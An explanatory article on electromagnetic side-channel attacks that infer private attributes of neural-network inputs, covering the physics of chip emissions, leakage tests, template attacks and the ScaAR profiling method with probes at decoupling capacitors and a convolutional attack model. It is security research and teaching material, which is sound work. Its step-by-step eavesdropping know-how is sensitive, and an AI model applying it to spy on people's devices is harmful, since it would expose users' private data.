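# Electromagnetic side-channel attacks that recover attributes of neural-network inputs

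## What does the attacker learn, and from what?

In an electromagnetic side-channel attack on a neural network, the attacker tries to learn something private by measuring the field around the chip that runs the network. The chip computes by switching tiny currents, which produce a magnetic field that depends in part on the numbers in the calculation. Anyone who holds a small antenna close enough can record the field and search the recording for signs of those numbers. Much of the early research used this method to copy networks. More recently, researchers have used it to learn about the inputs people give to networks. They often try to learn one fact about an input, such as that a photograph shows a dog, rather than recover the whole photograph.

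### Layers, weights and labels

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in stages called layers. In the plainest kind, each layer consists of units ("neurons"). Every unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more stored number called a bias, and puts the sum through a simple function f:

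output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A popular activation function f is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small block of weights across the image and repeat the same multiplications and additions at each position. A network's architecture is the number, kind and size of its layers, together with the choice of f. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do completely different jobs.

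Developers train a network by running it on many examples with known answers and adjusting its weights until the outputs are right. The weights then stay fixed, and each run on a new input is called an inference. The attacker measures the device's electromagnetic emissions during inference. A classifier's inference produces a class label, one item from a fixed list such as "dog" or "truck". This label usually matches the input's true class, but it can differ. If the network labels a blurred image of a dog "cat", the true class is still dog.

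Neural networks increasingly run on small devices near the user, such as phones, cameras, the Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer about the size of a bank card), and boards with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to speed up a particular network. This is partly for privacy. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) note that people run language models locally so that sensitive prompts never travel to a remote server. But the chip then sits in a public or accessible place, often with little physical protection, where a stranger may be able to get near it.

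### What cryptographers already knew

A side channel is a physical by-product of computing that carries information about the data, such as the time a calculation takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic field it gives off. Cryptographers encountered the problem first. A chip can leak the key even when the cipher it runs is mathematically sound. Timing attacks appeared in the open literature in 1996, and Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, extended the idea to power consumption. They also mention that the US government had spent heavily on TEMPEST, a classified programme to prevent leaks of secrets through electromagnetic emanations. By 2001, researchers outside government had recovered complete keys from three different chips using only their electromagnetic fields.

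There are two classic ways to extract a secret from such a recording, called a trace, which is a list of voltages from the probe. The first is to plot the trace and read the key from the shape of the curve, which works with some ciphers. For example, a straightforward implementation of RSA squares a number for every bit of the key and then multiplies only if the bit is 1, so a person who can tell a squaring from a multiplication in the plot can read off the bits in order.

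If inspecting the traces by eye doesn't reveal the secret, the attacker can use correlation analysis. The attacker guesses a small piece of the secret, works out which values the chip would have handled if the guess were right, and checks how well those values predict the measured traces. The attacker keeps the guess that fits best and moves on to the next piece. Working in pieces makes the attack feasible, since there are too many possible keys to test every one.

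Both methods carry over to neural networks, with the weights in the place of the key.

### Four things to aim at

*SoK*, a systematic review of the field (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), lists three things an attacker might want from a deployed network: its architecture, its weights and its inputs. In discussing inputs, it relaxes the goal from recovering the whole input to recovering a single attribute, such as its class. This is a fourth target, for which the attacker needs much less prior knowledge.

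| Target | What the attacker ends up with | What the attacker usually needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number, kind and size of the layers | Sometimes the inputs, often nothing |
| Weights | A working copy of the network | The architecture and the inputs |
| Whole input | The picture itself, or its outline | The architecture, and usually the weights for exact pixel values |
| Attribute | One fact about the input | Neither; but the attacker needs labelled traces from a similar device |

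The victims differ too. Architecture and weights are trade secrets, and the company that trained the network loses by their theft. Inputs and their attributes concern the user. (The list isn't closed. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) takes up yet another target, whether a given record was in the data used for training.)

*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ScaAR attack, argues that learning one attribute of an input can be enough to violate someone's privacy, whereas an attacker must recover a cipher's key exactly for it to work. If a hospital device processes a patient's medical report, an eavesdropper who learns that the patient has a certain disease has already done the damage, and the rest of the report would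 add little to it. Similarly, a few sensitive words in a conversation with a chatbot may be most of what the user wanted to keep private.

The attacker learns only about an attribute chosen in advance. For example, an attacker who has prepared to detect one disease learns nothing about the rest of the patient's file, however serious. The medical case is an illustration, since Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on everyday pictures, using each picture's class as a stand-in for the private attribute.

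### Where the attacker stands

Their scenario for the attack involves a phone. Modern phones use neural networks to label stored photographs so that the owner can search them. The attacker gets hold of a phone of a similar make, runs a variety of pictures through it with an antenna alongside, and notes for each recording what the picture showed. From these labelled traces the attacker trains a classifier, the attack model, to predict the attribute from the trace. Security researchers call this preparation profiling. Then the attacker hides an antenna near the victim's locked phone and listens. (Nobody attacked a phone in the study. The devices on the bench were an FPGA board and two models of Raspberry Pi.)

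The attacker needs to be near the victim's device at least once, to own or borrow a sufficiently similar one, and to have an antenna, an oscilloscope, usually an amplifier, and a computer that can train the attack model. The attacker is passive, meaning that the device runs normally and nobody tampers with it. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) also call an attacker passive if they feed chosen inputs to the device, since this is ordinary, authorised use. In the phone scenario, the attacker doesn't feed chosen inputs to the victim's device.

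Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim network's weights, input or output. This rules out older methods based on correlation analysis for an attacker who only listens, because they need the weights to test guesses about an input, and known inputs to recover the weights. An attacker may still be able to get the weights if they are public or, as Méndez Real and Salvador point out, if somebody has reverse-engineered the network beforehand. Even then, the attacker gets only one chance at each input. A security camera, for example, never films exactly the same frame twice, so the attacker cannot average out the noise over repeated runs.

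Privacy researchers have long studied what an attacker can infer about an input from a model's ordinary outputs, without an antenna. An attacker who can read a chatbot's answer can train a second model to tell whether the prompt was about business or computer code, or can ask the chatbot what question might have produced that answer. These attacks require a visible output. When a classifier's output is visible, a probe beside the chip adds little, because the attacker can already read the label. The physical attack is most useful when the output is hidden, as on a locked phone or in a camera that receives encrypted images and decrypts them only for inference.

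*FeatureBleed* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It infers private attributes from how long an inference takes, so the attacker needs a clock but no antenna. The attack identified surgical procedure codes correctly about 61% of the time on two kinds of Intel hardware and about 70% of the time on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

### The pictures in the experiments

Most experiments on image classifiers use one of three collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 per class. ImageNet-10 contains photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, in classes chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10.

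Each of the three datasets has ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time, which is the baseline for every accuracy reported below. The baseline for MNIST is a little higher because the digits are not equally common. In one test set of 1,000 digits that Horváth and colleagues used, 127 were ones, so an attacker who always answered "one" would have been right 12.7% of the time.

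These pictures come from standard datasets that researchers use to compare results, and none of them is private. The MNIST pictures are very simple, each showing a light digit on a plain dark background.

### From stolen weights to guessed attributes

Méndez Real and Salvador date the field to 2018. Later papers build most directly on *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), which showed that an attacker could reverse-engineer an entire small network from its electromagnetic emissions. The researchers ran networks on two microcontrollers, the small processors found in fitness trackers and household gadgets. They opened the chip packaging to get a cleaner signal and put a probe over the chip. They supplied the random inputs themselves, so they knew the values.

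The attackers recovered the network one layer at a time. Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so on small networks they could count the neurons by eye. They identified each neuron's activation function by how long it took. On the simpler of the two chips, ReLU needed about 6 microseconds and softmax, a function common in the last layer, more than 800. For each weight, they used correlation analysis, trying candidate values against the known inputs. To find where one layer ended and the next began, they tested a neuron under two assumptions, that it received the current layer's inputs or that it received the outputs of the neurons already recovered, and kept the one that fitted the traces better. Once they had solved a layer, they could compute its outputs and use them as the known inputs for the next.

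The copies were nearly as accurate as the originals. A digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each scored 98.16% on MNIST, and its reconstruction scored 98.15%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 78.47% and 78.11%. Small errors in the recovered weights hardly mattered, unlike in cryptography, where a nearly correct key is useless. The attacker must already know the inputs, so they can use the method to steal the network but not to spy on its user. Batina and colleagues expected the method to work through intact packaging with better antennas, but they did not test this.

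Later groups extended weight theft to larger hardware. *Kraken* (2026), for example, uses the electromagnetic field to target weights in graphics processors. But small errors may not stay harmless as networks grow. Horváth and colleagues simulated the theft of MobileNet, a widely used image network, by adding noise to its weights. To keep its accuracy above 77.8%, the stolen weights had to match the true ones with a correlation of more than 0.9994. The best extraction they knew of reached 99.75%, which is too low because errors in early layers spoil the calculations for later ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) likewise argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think.

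That difficulty also affects anyone who wants to recover inputs with stolen weights, so Horváth and colleagues tried to do without them. They ran a digit classifier on an FPGA board, recorded its electromagnetic field, and labelled each trace with the digit in the picture. They then trained an attack model on nine tenths of the traces, with no information about the network's architecture or weights. It identified the digit correctly in 886 of the remaining 1,000 traces, although they had learned nothing from inspecting the traces by eye. The experiment was a proof of concept, using one board and the easiest of the image sets.

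In ScaAR, which followed in January 2025, the review's four authors and two colleagues extended the approach to more networks, colour pictures and a Raspberry Pi. Part of the group returned to FPGAs in *Focus Session* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) to study what they call semantic leakage, the escape of high-level properties of the data, such as its class, through a side channel. Lejla Batina of Radboud University co-wrote every paper in this line of work, from *CSI NN* onward, so the case for attribute recovery still relies heavily on one laboratory's measurements.

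She also co-authored the October 2026 paper by Alhalawani and colleagues, which targets text instead of pictures. They placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 and identified which of 50 health- and privacy-related words a language model was generating.

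## Why does the field around a chip depend on the data inside it?

A chip holds each bit of a number as a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. The wire and the transistors connected to it store a little charge, like a capacitor. Transistors change a 0 to a 1 by connecting the wire to the power supply, which lets charge flow in, and change it back by connecting the wire to ground, which lets the charge drain away. A wire that keeps its value draws almost no current. The chip's current therefore depends on how many bits change at each step, which depends on the numbers in the calculation.

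### From a switching transistor to a trace

Morse, Kerrison and Eder (2016), in *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing*, divide a processor's power into two parts. Static power flows for as long as the chip is on, whatever it is doing. Dynamic power comes from switching:

P = αCV²f

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits that switch, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the proportion of the chip that switches in each clock cycle. On a given chip at a fixed speed, C, V and f stay the same, so the data affects the power through α.

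How much the data affects power varies from chip to chip. On the Xcore XS1-L, a simple embedded processor, Morse and colleagues attributed about half of the dynamic power to the values being processed. They expect a smaller share on larger, more complex processors, but the effect can be large even on a graphics processor. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) recounts a test in which Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on an Nvidia A100, once with every entry set to a fixed value and once with random entries. The random matrices drew 67% more power. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that bit flips are the likely cause of this kind of gap, since each of the A100's 3,456 high-precision multiply-and-add units has 192 input bits that may change from one cycle to the next. In another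 set of A100 experiments, by Gregersen and colleagues, the values changed the power by up to nearly 40% while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond, so an attacker who could measure only time would have learned nothing from those runs.

The next step is from current to field. A current produces a magnetic field around the wire that carries it, and the field rises and falls with the current. The attacker's probe is a small loop of wire. When the field through the loop changes, it induces a voltage in the loop, and the faster the change, the higher the voltage. For a loop of area A at a distance r from a long straight wire, the voltage is roughly

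voltage = (μ₀A / 2πr) × (rate of change of the current)

where μ₀ is a physical constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units. Suppose the current in a supply line rises by 10 milliamps in a nanosecond, and a loop of one square millimetre sits a millimetre away. The loop then produces about 2 millivolts, which an oscilloscope can pick up. A steady current would induce nothing, however strong it was. Moving the loop twice as far away would halve the voltage, and on a real board the signal falls faster than that, because the current returns along a nearby path whose field partly cancels the first.

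The oscilloscope reads this voltage at regular intervals to make the trace. The clock is usually the trace's most obvious feature. As Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, a processor's circuits draw a burst of current at each rising edge of the clock, which makes the chip emit at the clock frequency. Different instructions use different circuits, so the bursts vary in size. The chip's activity therefore varies the strength of the clock signal, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a steady wave to carry sound. If a processor repeats a short loop of instructions, extra peaks appear in the signal's spectrum on either side of the clock frequency, at distances set by how often the loop repeats.

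### Counting the bits

Researchers mostly use one of two simple models to predict how a calculation will affect the trace. One, the Hamming-distance model, takes the current to be proportional to the number of bits that flip when a new value replaces an old one. This number is the Hamming distance between the two values. For example, replacing 0110 with 0101 flips the last two bits, so the distance is 2. The model suits a register, a small store inside the chip that holds one number at a time. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) models an accelerator's registers this way and treats multiplication as a series of additions, each with its own switching energy.

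The Hamming weight of a number is how many 1s it has in binary, so 0110 has a weight of 2. The Hamming-weight model assumes the current is proportional to the weight of the new value. This weight equals the Hamming distance if the wires return to zero between values. The model is also convenient for an attacker who doesn't know the previous value.

A chip might multiply a network weight of 93, which is 01011101 in binary, by an 8-bit input and add the product to a running total of 10,000. A basic multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, adding one shifted copy of the weight for every 1 in the input's binary form.

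| | Input 0 | Input 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weight to add up | 0 | 8 |
| Product | 0 | 23,715 |
| 1s in the product (Hamming weight) | 0 | 8 |
| New running total | 10,000 | 33,715 |
| Bits that flip in the total (Hamming distance) | 0 | 7 |

An input of zero adds nothing to the total, while an input of 255 makes the adders switch and flips seven bits of the total. Both models predict a larger current for 255.

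The field depends on the number's bits, though, rather than its size. An input of 128 is also large, but it contains a single 1, and its product with 93 has only five. The order of the inputs matters too. If the register that holds the product contains 23,715 and the next product is 0, eight bits flip back to 0, so under the Hamming-distance model a single zero after a large value still produces a signal. A long run of zeros, which could be a black background in a picture, produces little.

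### Why capacitors are good places to listen

A circuit board's main power supply responds too slowly to provide bursts of current that last a few nanoseconds or less, so engineers put small decoupling capacitors close to the chip. These capacitors store charge, release it during a burst and then recharge. Much of the rapidly changing current therefore passes through them. They are often on the back of the board, where an attacker can reach them with a probe without opening the chip.

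Bae and colleagues found the same spectral pattern at the capacitors on a processor's supply line as at the silicon. This supports the idea that the capacitors carry signals of the chip's activity outside it. In the ScaAR experiments, Liu and colleagues moved a probe around the board while the network ran and chose to measure at a capacitor on the back, where the signal was strong and had little noise.

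The best capacitor for one design may be a poor choice for another. In *Focus Session*, their later study of FPGA designs, Liu and colleagues mapped the field at 36 points across the back of the chip and found strong emissions only at certain spots. These spots depended on where the design's circuits lay on the chip, so the same network could leak in different places on the same board.

### All-zero pictures

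Before trying to recognise dogs and trucks, Liu and colleagues made a much easier comparison. They ran SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on a ZCU104, a development board with an AMD-Xilinx FPGA. They fed it images whose pixel values were all zero, and then ordinary images. The two sets of traces looked clearly different, including in a close-up of the beginning. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no accuracy or other measure of the difference.

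They took the result as a sign that the accelerator may skip multiplications by zero, which saves time and energy because the product is always zero. Skipping would give an eavesdropper a good deal of information about the input, because the zeros in a network depend on it. In the later layers, for example, ReLU produces zeros in different places for a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck.

However, the experiment doesn't show whether the accelerator skips zeros or multiplies by them. As the example with 93 shows, multiplying by zero also switches fewer bits, so the traces should differ either way. The accelerator's design is confidential, and Liu and colleagues call skipping only "a possible optimization". The experiment did show that the field depends on the input, but an all-zero image is the most extreme input one could choose, and two ordinary photographs differ far less from each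 other than either does from a blank image.

### Testing for a smaller difference

Researchers use a leakage test to detect differences between traces that are too small to see. They sort the traces into two groups and check, at each time sample, whether the groups' average voltages differ by more than noise would explain. In cryptography, one group usually comes from a fixed input and the other from random inputs. To test whether traces reveal an input's class, Liu and colleagues compared traces from one class with randomly chosen traces from the other classes.

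The usual statistic is Welch's t:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the groups' average voltages at that sample, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. The denominator is the difference that noise alone would typically produce. By convention, researchers report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any sample. If there is no leak, a single sample crosses that line by chance about 6.8 times in a million.

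The rule is still standard. In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) followed the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 to test a chip running the AES cipher. The test found 84 samples over the threshold in the power traces and 10 in the electromagnetic traces. Liu and colleagues tested one class of CIFAR-10 images against the rest on the ZCU104, and their results also crossed the threshold, near the network's first convolution.

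Suppose that a researcher has 500 traces of dogs and 500 of other things. At one sample the averages are 0.4 mV apart, and in each group the readings have a standard deviation of 1 mV. Then

t = 0.4 / √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 6.3

The leak is well over the threshold, but it barely helps an attacker who has one new trace and wants to know whether the input image shows a dog. If the noise follows a bell curve and the two groups are equally common, the attacker's best guess from that sample is the group whose average is closer to the reading. This guess is right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

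More traces would raise t without improving the guess. With 50,000 traces in each group, the same 0.4 mV gives a t of 63, and the guess is still right 58% of the time. Even a difference of 0.04 mV would then give a t of 6.3, but the guess would be right only about 51% of the time. A high t is strong evidence of a difference, even a very small one. Durvaux and Standaert (2015), in *From Improved Leakage Detection to the Detection of Points of Interests*, likewise distinguish between detecting a leak and determining whether anyone can exploit it.

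An attacker guesses more accurately by combining samples. If 100 samples each had a 0.4 mV difference and independent noise, a guess based on all of them would be right about 98% of the time. In real traces, neighbouring samples share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller, but it is still why attack models in this field use long stretches of a trace rather than a single point.

### Millions of chances to be wrong

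Without any leak, a single sample has a 6.8 in a million chance of crossing 4.5, but a trace may contain millions of samples. Alhalawani and colleagues, who attacked the language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, tested traces of about 11 million samples and counted any crossing as a leak. Chance alone would give roughly 11,000,000 × 0.0000068 ≈ 75 crossings. The traces in the 2026 FPGA study had between half a million and five million samples, for which the same calculation gives 3 to 34.

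In *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues treated the samples as independent and calculated how often a device with no leak would fail the test. They also calculated the threshold at which only 1% of such devices would fail.

| Samples in the trace | Leak-free devices that fail at 4.5 | Threshold at which 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.42 |
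| 10,000 | 6.6% | 4.89 |
| 100,000 | 49.6% | 5.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.73 |
| 10,000,000 | practically all | 6.11 |

For only one leak-free device in a thousand to fail at ten million samples, the threshold has to be 6.47. The dog example's t of 6.3 exceeds the first of these stricter thresholds but not the second. Ding and colleagues also proposed a test that uses all the samples together instead of only the highest t. It can detect a leak spread over many samples, none of which stands out.

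Measurements on a real chip gave fewer false alarms than this table suggests. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) took electromagnetic traces of a microcontroller running encryption software and labelled them at random, so any leak the test found had to be false. With 13,000 to 20,000 samples per trace, a single test at the end raised a false alarm in 0 to 4.7% of trials, compared with the 8 to 13% or so expected if the samples were independent. Much of the gap is probably because neighbouring samples share noise, which makes chance threshold crossings come in clusters. When they tested after every 1,000 traces and counted a crossing at any check, the false alarm rate rose to between 2.7% and 12.9%.

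False crossings have simple remedies. *Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool that automatically removes leaks from cryptographic code, shows several false crossings of the 4.5 threshold in an experiment where both groups had random inputs, and raises the threshold to 6.71. It also notes that repeating the test can confirm a real leak. A real leak should appear at the same place in a fresh set of traces, while most chance crossings will move.

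Other evidence suggests that the language-model leak was real. Alhalawani and colleagues later recognised words in traces that their attack model had not seen during training, and chance crossings of the t-test threshold could not have helped with that. Success on held-out traces is much better evidence of a leak than a t above 4.5, as long as the test traces are separate from the training ones. The t-test is more useful for showing where in a trace to look, although a long trace needs a higher threshold for that too.

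### When the averages are the same

Welch's test compares averages, so it can miss a leak that changes the readings without changing their average. For example, if one group's readings at a certain sample are 1, 2, 7 and 8 mV and the other's are 3, 4, 5 and 6 mV, both groups average 4.5 mV and t is zero, even though the first group is more spread out.

Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose the Anderson–Darling test for neural networks instead. It compares the whole distribution of readings. With n readings in each group, the researcher sorts all 2n from lowest to highest and goes up the list, counting how many of the lowest i readings belong to the first group. Call this count Mᵢ. If the groups don't differ, it should stay close to half of i. The statistic adds up the squared departures from half:

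A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i(2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the list, so unusually low or high readings count for more. The eight readings above give an A² of about 1.1, close to the average of about 1 when the groups don't differ. But if each group had 100 readings arranged in the same pattern, with the first group in the outer quarters and the second in the middle, A² would be about 25 and t would still be zero. Mikulec and colleagues set the threshold at 11.18, which A² exceeds by chance at a single sample as rarely as t exceeds 4.5.

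They tried the test on a microcontroller that computed a single neuron of a digit classifier, with 784 inputs, and measured power rather than the electromagnetic field. The program was protected by shuffling, so it did the 784 multiplications in a new random order each time. At any given moment, only a few of the traces captured the multiplication of interest, so its effect on the average nearly vanished. They varied only the first pixel and took 25,000 traces for each group, alternating between the groups so that slow drift in the equipment would affect both equally.

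In four versions of the experiment, A² stayed above its threshold from about 20,000 traces per group onward, while the highest t fluctuated around 4.5. In one version, A² crossed its threshold at three samples, although t stayed below 4.5 throughout the trace.

Three crossings are not many. The threshold of 11.18, like 4.5, applies to each sample separately, so long traces can still produce crossings by chance in the new test. With the 108,300 samples analysed, chance alone would produce about 0.7 crossings on average, and three or more about 4% of the time if the samples were independent. The crossings persisted in all four versions as traces were added, which is stronger evidence than their number.

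Mikulec and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could use what the test found. They picked the two most prominent peaks of A² and, separately, of t. For each pair, they ran a correlation analysis on 50,000 traces to find the exponent of the weight that multiplied the first pixel. The exponent is the part of a stored number that fixes its size to within a factor of two. The correct exponent rose to first place among the candidates with the A² peaks but stayed lower with the t peaks.

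This was a modest success. They assumed the attacker already knew the weight lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and tried values in steps of 0.0001, which leaves only 14 possible exponents. They tested one weight, on one neuron, with known inputs. The result is a good reason to use the Anderson–Darling test on shuffled programs, where comparing averages works badly. They did not examine whether it would also do better at finding the class of a picture in electromagnetic traces.

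## How is the attack carried out?

A leakage test shows that two groups of traces differ, but an eavesdropper has to identify which group a new trace belongs to. To do this, ScaAR first trains an attack model on labelled traces in a profiling phase, then uses the model to predict the attribute from a single trace of the victim's device.

### Collecting the traces

After finding a capacitor with a strong, clean signal, Liu and colleagues held a near-field probe over it and passed the signal through an amplifier to an oscilloscope. The neural-network circuits on the FPGA ran at 100 MHz, so the oscilloscope, which took 2.5 billion readings a second, recorded 25 readings per clock cycle. The researchers slowed a Raspberry Pi 3 to 600 MHz to suit the oscilloscope, which gave them about four readings per cycle.

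The oscilloscope has to start recording when the inference begins. On the FPGA board, the electromagnetic signal itself was enough to trigger the recording. The neural-network circuits are in a different part of the chip from the ordinary processor, and the signal rises clearly above the noise when they start work. On the Raspberry Pi, the researchers triggered the oscilloscope with a signal from one of the board's output pins. An eavesdropper wouldn't have that signal and would need to find the start of the inference in the recording.

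They then ran 10,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, or 13,000 from ImageNet, through each victim network and recorded one trace per image. They labeled each trace with the image's class, which the datasets supply. They used 90% of the traces to train and tune the attack model and kept the other 10% for the attack. The same board therefore served as both the attacker's device and the victim's in the main experiments.

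Profiling took between 2 and 30 hours, depending on the network and the pictures, or 0.7 to 11 seconds per trace for 10,000 traces. Some traces had tens of millions of readings. At one byte per reading, 10,000 traces of 10 million readings fill 100 gigabytes. The oscilloscope's memory was too small to hold a complete trace from the Raspberry Pis.

### The best possible guess

Call the trace x and the attribute a. The attacker should choose the a with the highest p(a | x), the probability of the attribute given the trace. No other rule is right more often, because a guess of a is right with exactly that probability. Bayes' rule breaks it into parts:

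p(a | x) = p(x | a) × p(a) / p(x)

Here p(x | a) is how likely the trace would be if the input had attribute a, and p(a) is how common the attribute is. The attacker can ignore p(x), which is the same for every a. If all the attributes are equally common, the best guess is the attribute that makes the trace most likely.

The values of an attribute often aren't equally common among victims. Suppose an attacker profiles a medical device with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and the attack model is right 98% of the time for both groups. In a hospital where 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, it will correctly flag 98 of them and wrongly flag 198 healthy people, so only a third of the people it flags are sick. The attacker can correct for this by adjusting p(a), if they know how common the disease is among the victims. This was barely an issue in the ScaAR experiments, because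 the profiling and test traces came from the same collections of pictures.

The classical way to estimate p(x | a) is the template attack, which Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, in *Template Attacks*, introduced in 2002 to recover cryptographic keys. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The attacker takes a device identical to the victim's and records many traces, typically a thousand, for each possible value of a small piece of the key. They average the traces for each value and pick the N time samples where the averages differ most. Then they measure how the noise varies at those samples, including how far the noise at one sample goes up and down with the noise at another. The average and the noise measurements together are the template. For a new trace,

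p(x | a) = exp(−½ (x − mₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (x − mₐ)) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σₐ|)

where mₐ is the average for value a, Σₐ is the covariance matrix, an N-by-N table of the noise measurements, and |Σₐ| is its determinant. The further the trace lies from the average, relative to the usual noise, the smaller the result. The attacker calculates it for every template and picks the largest.

If two classes are equally common and have the same noise, the proportion of right guesses is

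Φ(Δ/2), with Δ² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Δ measures how far apart the classes are compared with the noise. The formula accounts for both figures in the earlier dog example. One sample with averages 0.4 standard deviations apart has a Δ of 0.4, and Φ(0.2) ≈ 58%. With independent noise the squares add up, so 100 such samples give Δ² = 100 × 0.4² = 16, and Φ(2) ≈ 98%.

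An attacker who could repeat the same inference 100 times and average the readings at a single sample would also reach 98%, because the averaging cuts the noise to a tenth. A long trace of one run can therefore replace many short traces if the information is spread over many samples.

Identifying the right class among ten is harder than between two, because there are nine wrong classes to rule out. If every pair of classes is 4 apart, each wrong class fits better than the right one at most 2.3% of the time, so the guess is right at least 79% of the time.

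### When the noise is shared

Independent noise is the easy case. The table gives the same calculation for two others.

| Samples the attacker uses | Δ | Right guesses between two classes |
|---|---|---|
| One, with averages 0.4 standard deviations apart | 0.4 | 58% |
| 100 of these, with independent noise | 4 | 98% |
| 100 of these, with a noise correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 1.2 | 73% |
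| One of these, plus one with equal averages, with a noise correlation of 0.9 | 0.9 | 68% |

A small correlation between the noise in different samples removes most of the benefit of taking 100 of them, because they partly repeat the same error. But shared noise can also help. In the last row, the second sample contains no information about the class, so an attacker with only that sample would be right half the time. But it contains most of the noise in the first sample, which the attacker can subtract.

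Chari and colleagues showed how much the correlations between measurement points matter when they attacked RC4, a cipher that sets up its internal state from the key. They assumed that the attacker would see this setup only once, and measured power at 42 points in each round of it. When they treated the points as independent, they misclassified some similar keys as much as 35% of the time. They then built templates with the full covariance matrix for ten key bytes chosen because they were hard to tell apart. From a single trace, they identified the correct byte 99.3% of the time on average, and 98.1% of the time for the worst byte.

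### From templates to neural networks

Templates don't scale well to the traces in ScaAR. The covariance matrix for 42 points has 903 different entries, which is manageable. For a million points it has about 500 billion, and 9,000 traces are far too few to estimate them. So the attacker has to choose a few points first, but choosing those where the averages differ would miss the useful second sample in the last row of the table.

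Another difficulty is that a class of pictures, such as "dog", has no single signal. In the RC4 attack, the same key byte produces the same signal every time, and everything else is noise. But a white dog on grass and a black dog on a sofa put different numbers through the network, so their traces differ even with perfect equipment. The traces for a class therefore vary around their average for reasons that have little to do with measurement noise, and there's no reason to expect that variation to follow a bell curve.

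Deep-learning side-channel analysis avoids both problems by training a neural network to estimate p(a | x) directly, without a formula for the noise. The network also selects the informative points in the trace by itself, as Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues note. The method comes from attacks on cryptography. Perez, Karayalcin and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Scale and Shift Invariance in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Attacks* that it can break even protected devices with little preparation of the traces, sometimes from a single trace.

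ScaAR's main attack model is a one-dimensional convolutional network with four layers. It works like the networks that classify pictures, except that each small block of weights slides along the trace instead of across an image. One block might give a high output wherever the voltage rises sharply, another where it oscillates at a certain rate. Later layers combine these outputs into larger patterns. A classifier of this kind normally ends with one score z for each class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

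p(a | x) ≈ exp(zₐ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% scores 2.30. If it gives the correct class 50%, the score falls to 0.69. In the attack phase, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker feeds in the new trace and takes the class with the highest probability.

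Liu and colleagues cite the speaker-recognition network in *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) as the source of their attack model. Horváth and colleagues had already used an x-vector model to read digits from an FPGA's electromagnetic field. The original network processes a recording in 25-millisecond frames. Its first layer takes five neighbouring frames at a time, and by the third layer each output depends on 15. After the fifth layer, the network has 1,500 numbers for every frame. It replaces these with their means and standard deviations over the whole recording, which the remaining layers use to identify the speaker.

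ScaAR's attack model has to find what traces of different dogs share, much as a speaker-recognition network has to find what stays the same in a voice from one sentence to the next. Both need only a label for each recording, so Snyder and colleagues didn't need transcripts, and Liu and colleagues didn't need to know which calculation the chip was doing at each moment.

### What the attacker can do without

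This is also why ScaAR, unlike correlation analysis, doesn't need the victim network's weights. The weights affect the profiling traces the same way they affect the victim's trace, so the attack model learns their effect without anyone knowing their values.

Some earlier attacks on inputs relied on a known detail of the circuit's design, such as a step that skips zeros, and used a fixed threshold to separate dark pixels from light ones. Liu and colleagues had no such details of their FPGA accelerator. They used a ready-made system image for the board and left its processor and accelerator settings unchanged.

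The attacker also doesn't need to average traces over repeated runs. The researchers trained the attack model on single, noisy traces like those it would receive in an attack. Averaging the profiling traces would have trained it on cleaner signals than a victim's device provides. On the Raspberry Pi, they also kept the ordinary operating system, whose background programs and interruptions add noise.

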